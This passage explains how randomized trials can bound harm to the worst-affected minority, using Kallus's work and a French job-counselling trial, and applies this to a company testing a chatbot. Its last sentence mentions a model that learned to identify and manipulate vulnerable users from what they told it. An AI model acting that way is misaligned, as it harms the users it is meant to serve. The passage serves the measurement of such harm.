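where σ is the standard deviation of the individual effects. In the example σ is 7.28, and the formula gives 0.96 − 7.28 × 7 = −50, which is exactly right. But the company doesn't know σ. A trial shows only that it is no larger than the sum of the standard deviations of satisfaction in the two groups. If each of these is 20, σ could be as large as 40. The limit for the worst-affected half of users is then about −39 points. For the worst-affected 2% it is −279, which is no limit at all on a 100-point scale. The smaller the minority, the less a trial can promise about it without good predictors.

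For a yes-or-no outcome, Kallus shows in *What's the Harm?* that the overall average effect and the share of people harmed are enough to calculate the average effect on the worst-affected people. If the company regards an interest in finance as a benefit, the average effect on the worst-affected half of users is 0 in population A. In population B, 40% of all users lose their interest, so it is −0.4/0.5 = −0.8. Separating past finance readers from other users reduces the greatest possible share harmed to 15%, so the average effect on the worst-affected half can be no worse than −0.3.

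Kallus applied the method to a large French trial of job counselling to estimate what would happen if the government replaced a privately run programme with a public one. The share of people who found work within six months would rise by 1.22 percentage points on average, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. But after taking account of characteristics such as age, education, experience and the salary people hoped for, Kallus found that the average effect was negative in a group containing about 56% of the people in the trial. Some members of this group could still benefit, but a policymaker who saw only the overall average might wrongly conclude that the change was harmless.

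The result depended on which characteristics the analysis included. When it included only age, leaving school early, African origin and living in the Paris region, the method detected no significant risk. A company testing a chatbot would face the same problem, and the chatbot might have more information about its users than the company had recorded. The company could narrow that gap by including conversations from before the trial as a measured characteristic, since the model that learned to manipulate vulnerable users identified them from what they had told it.
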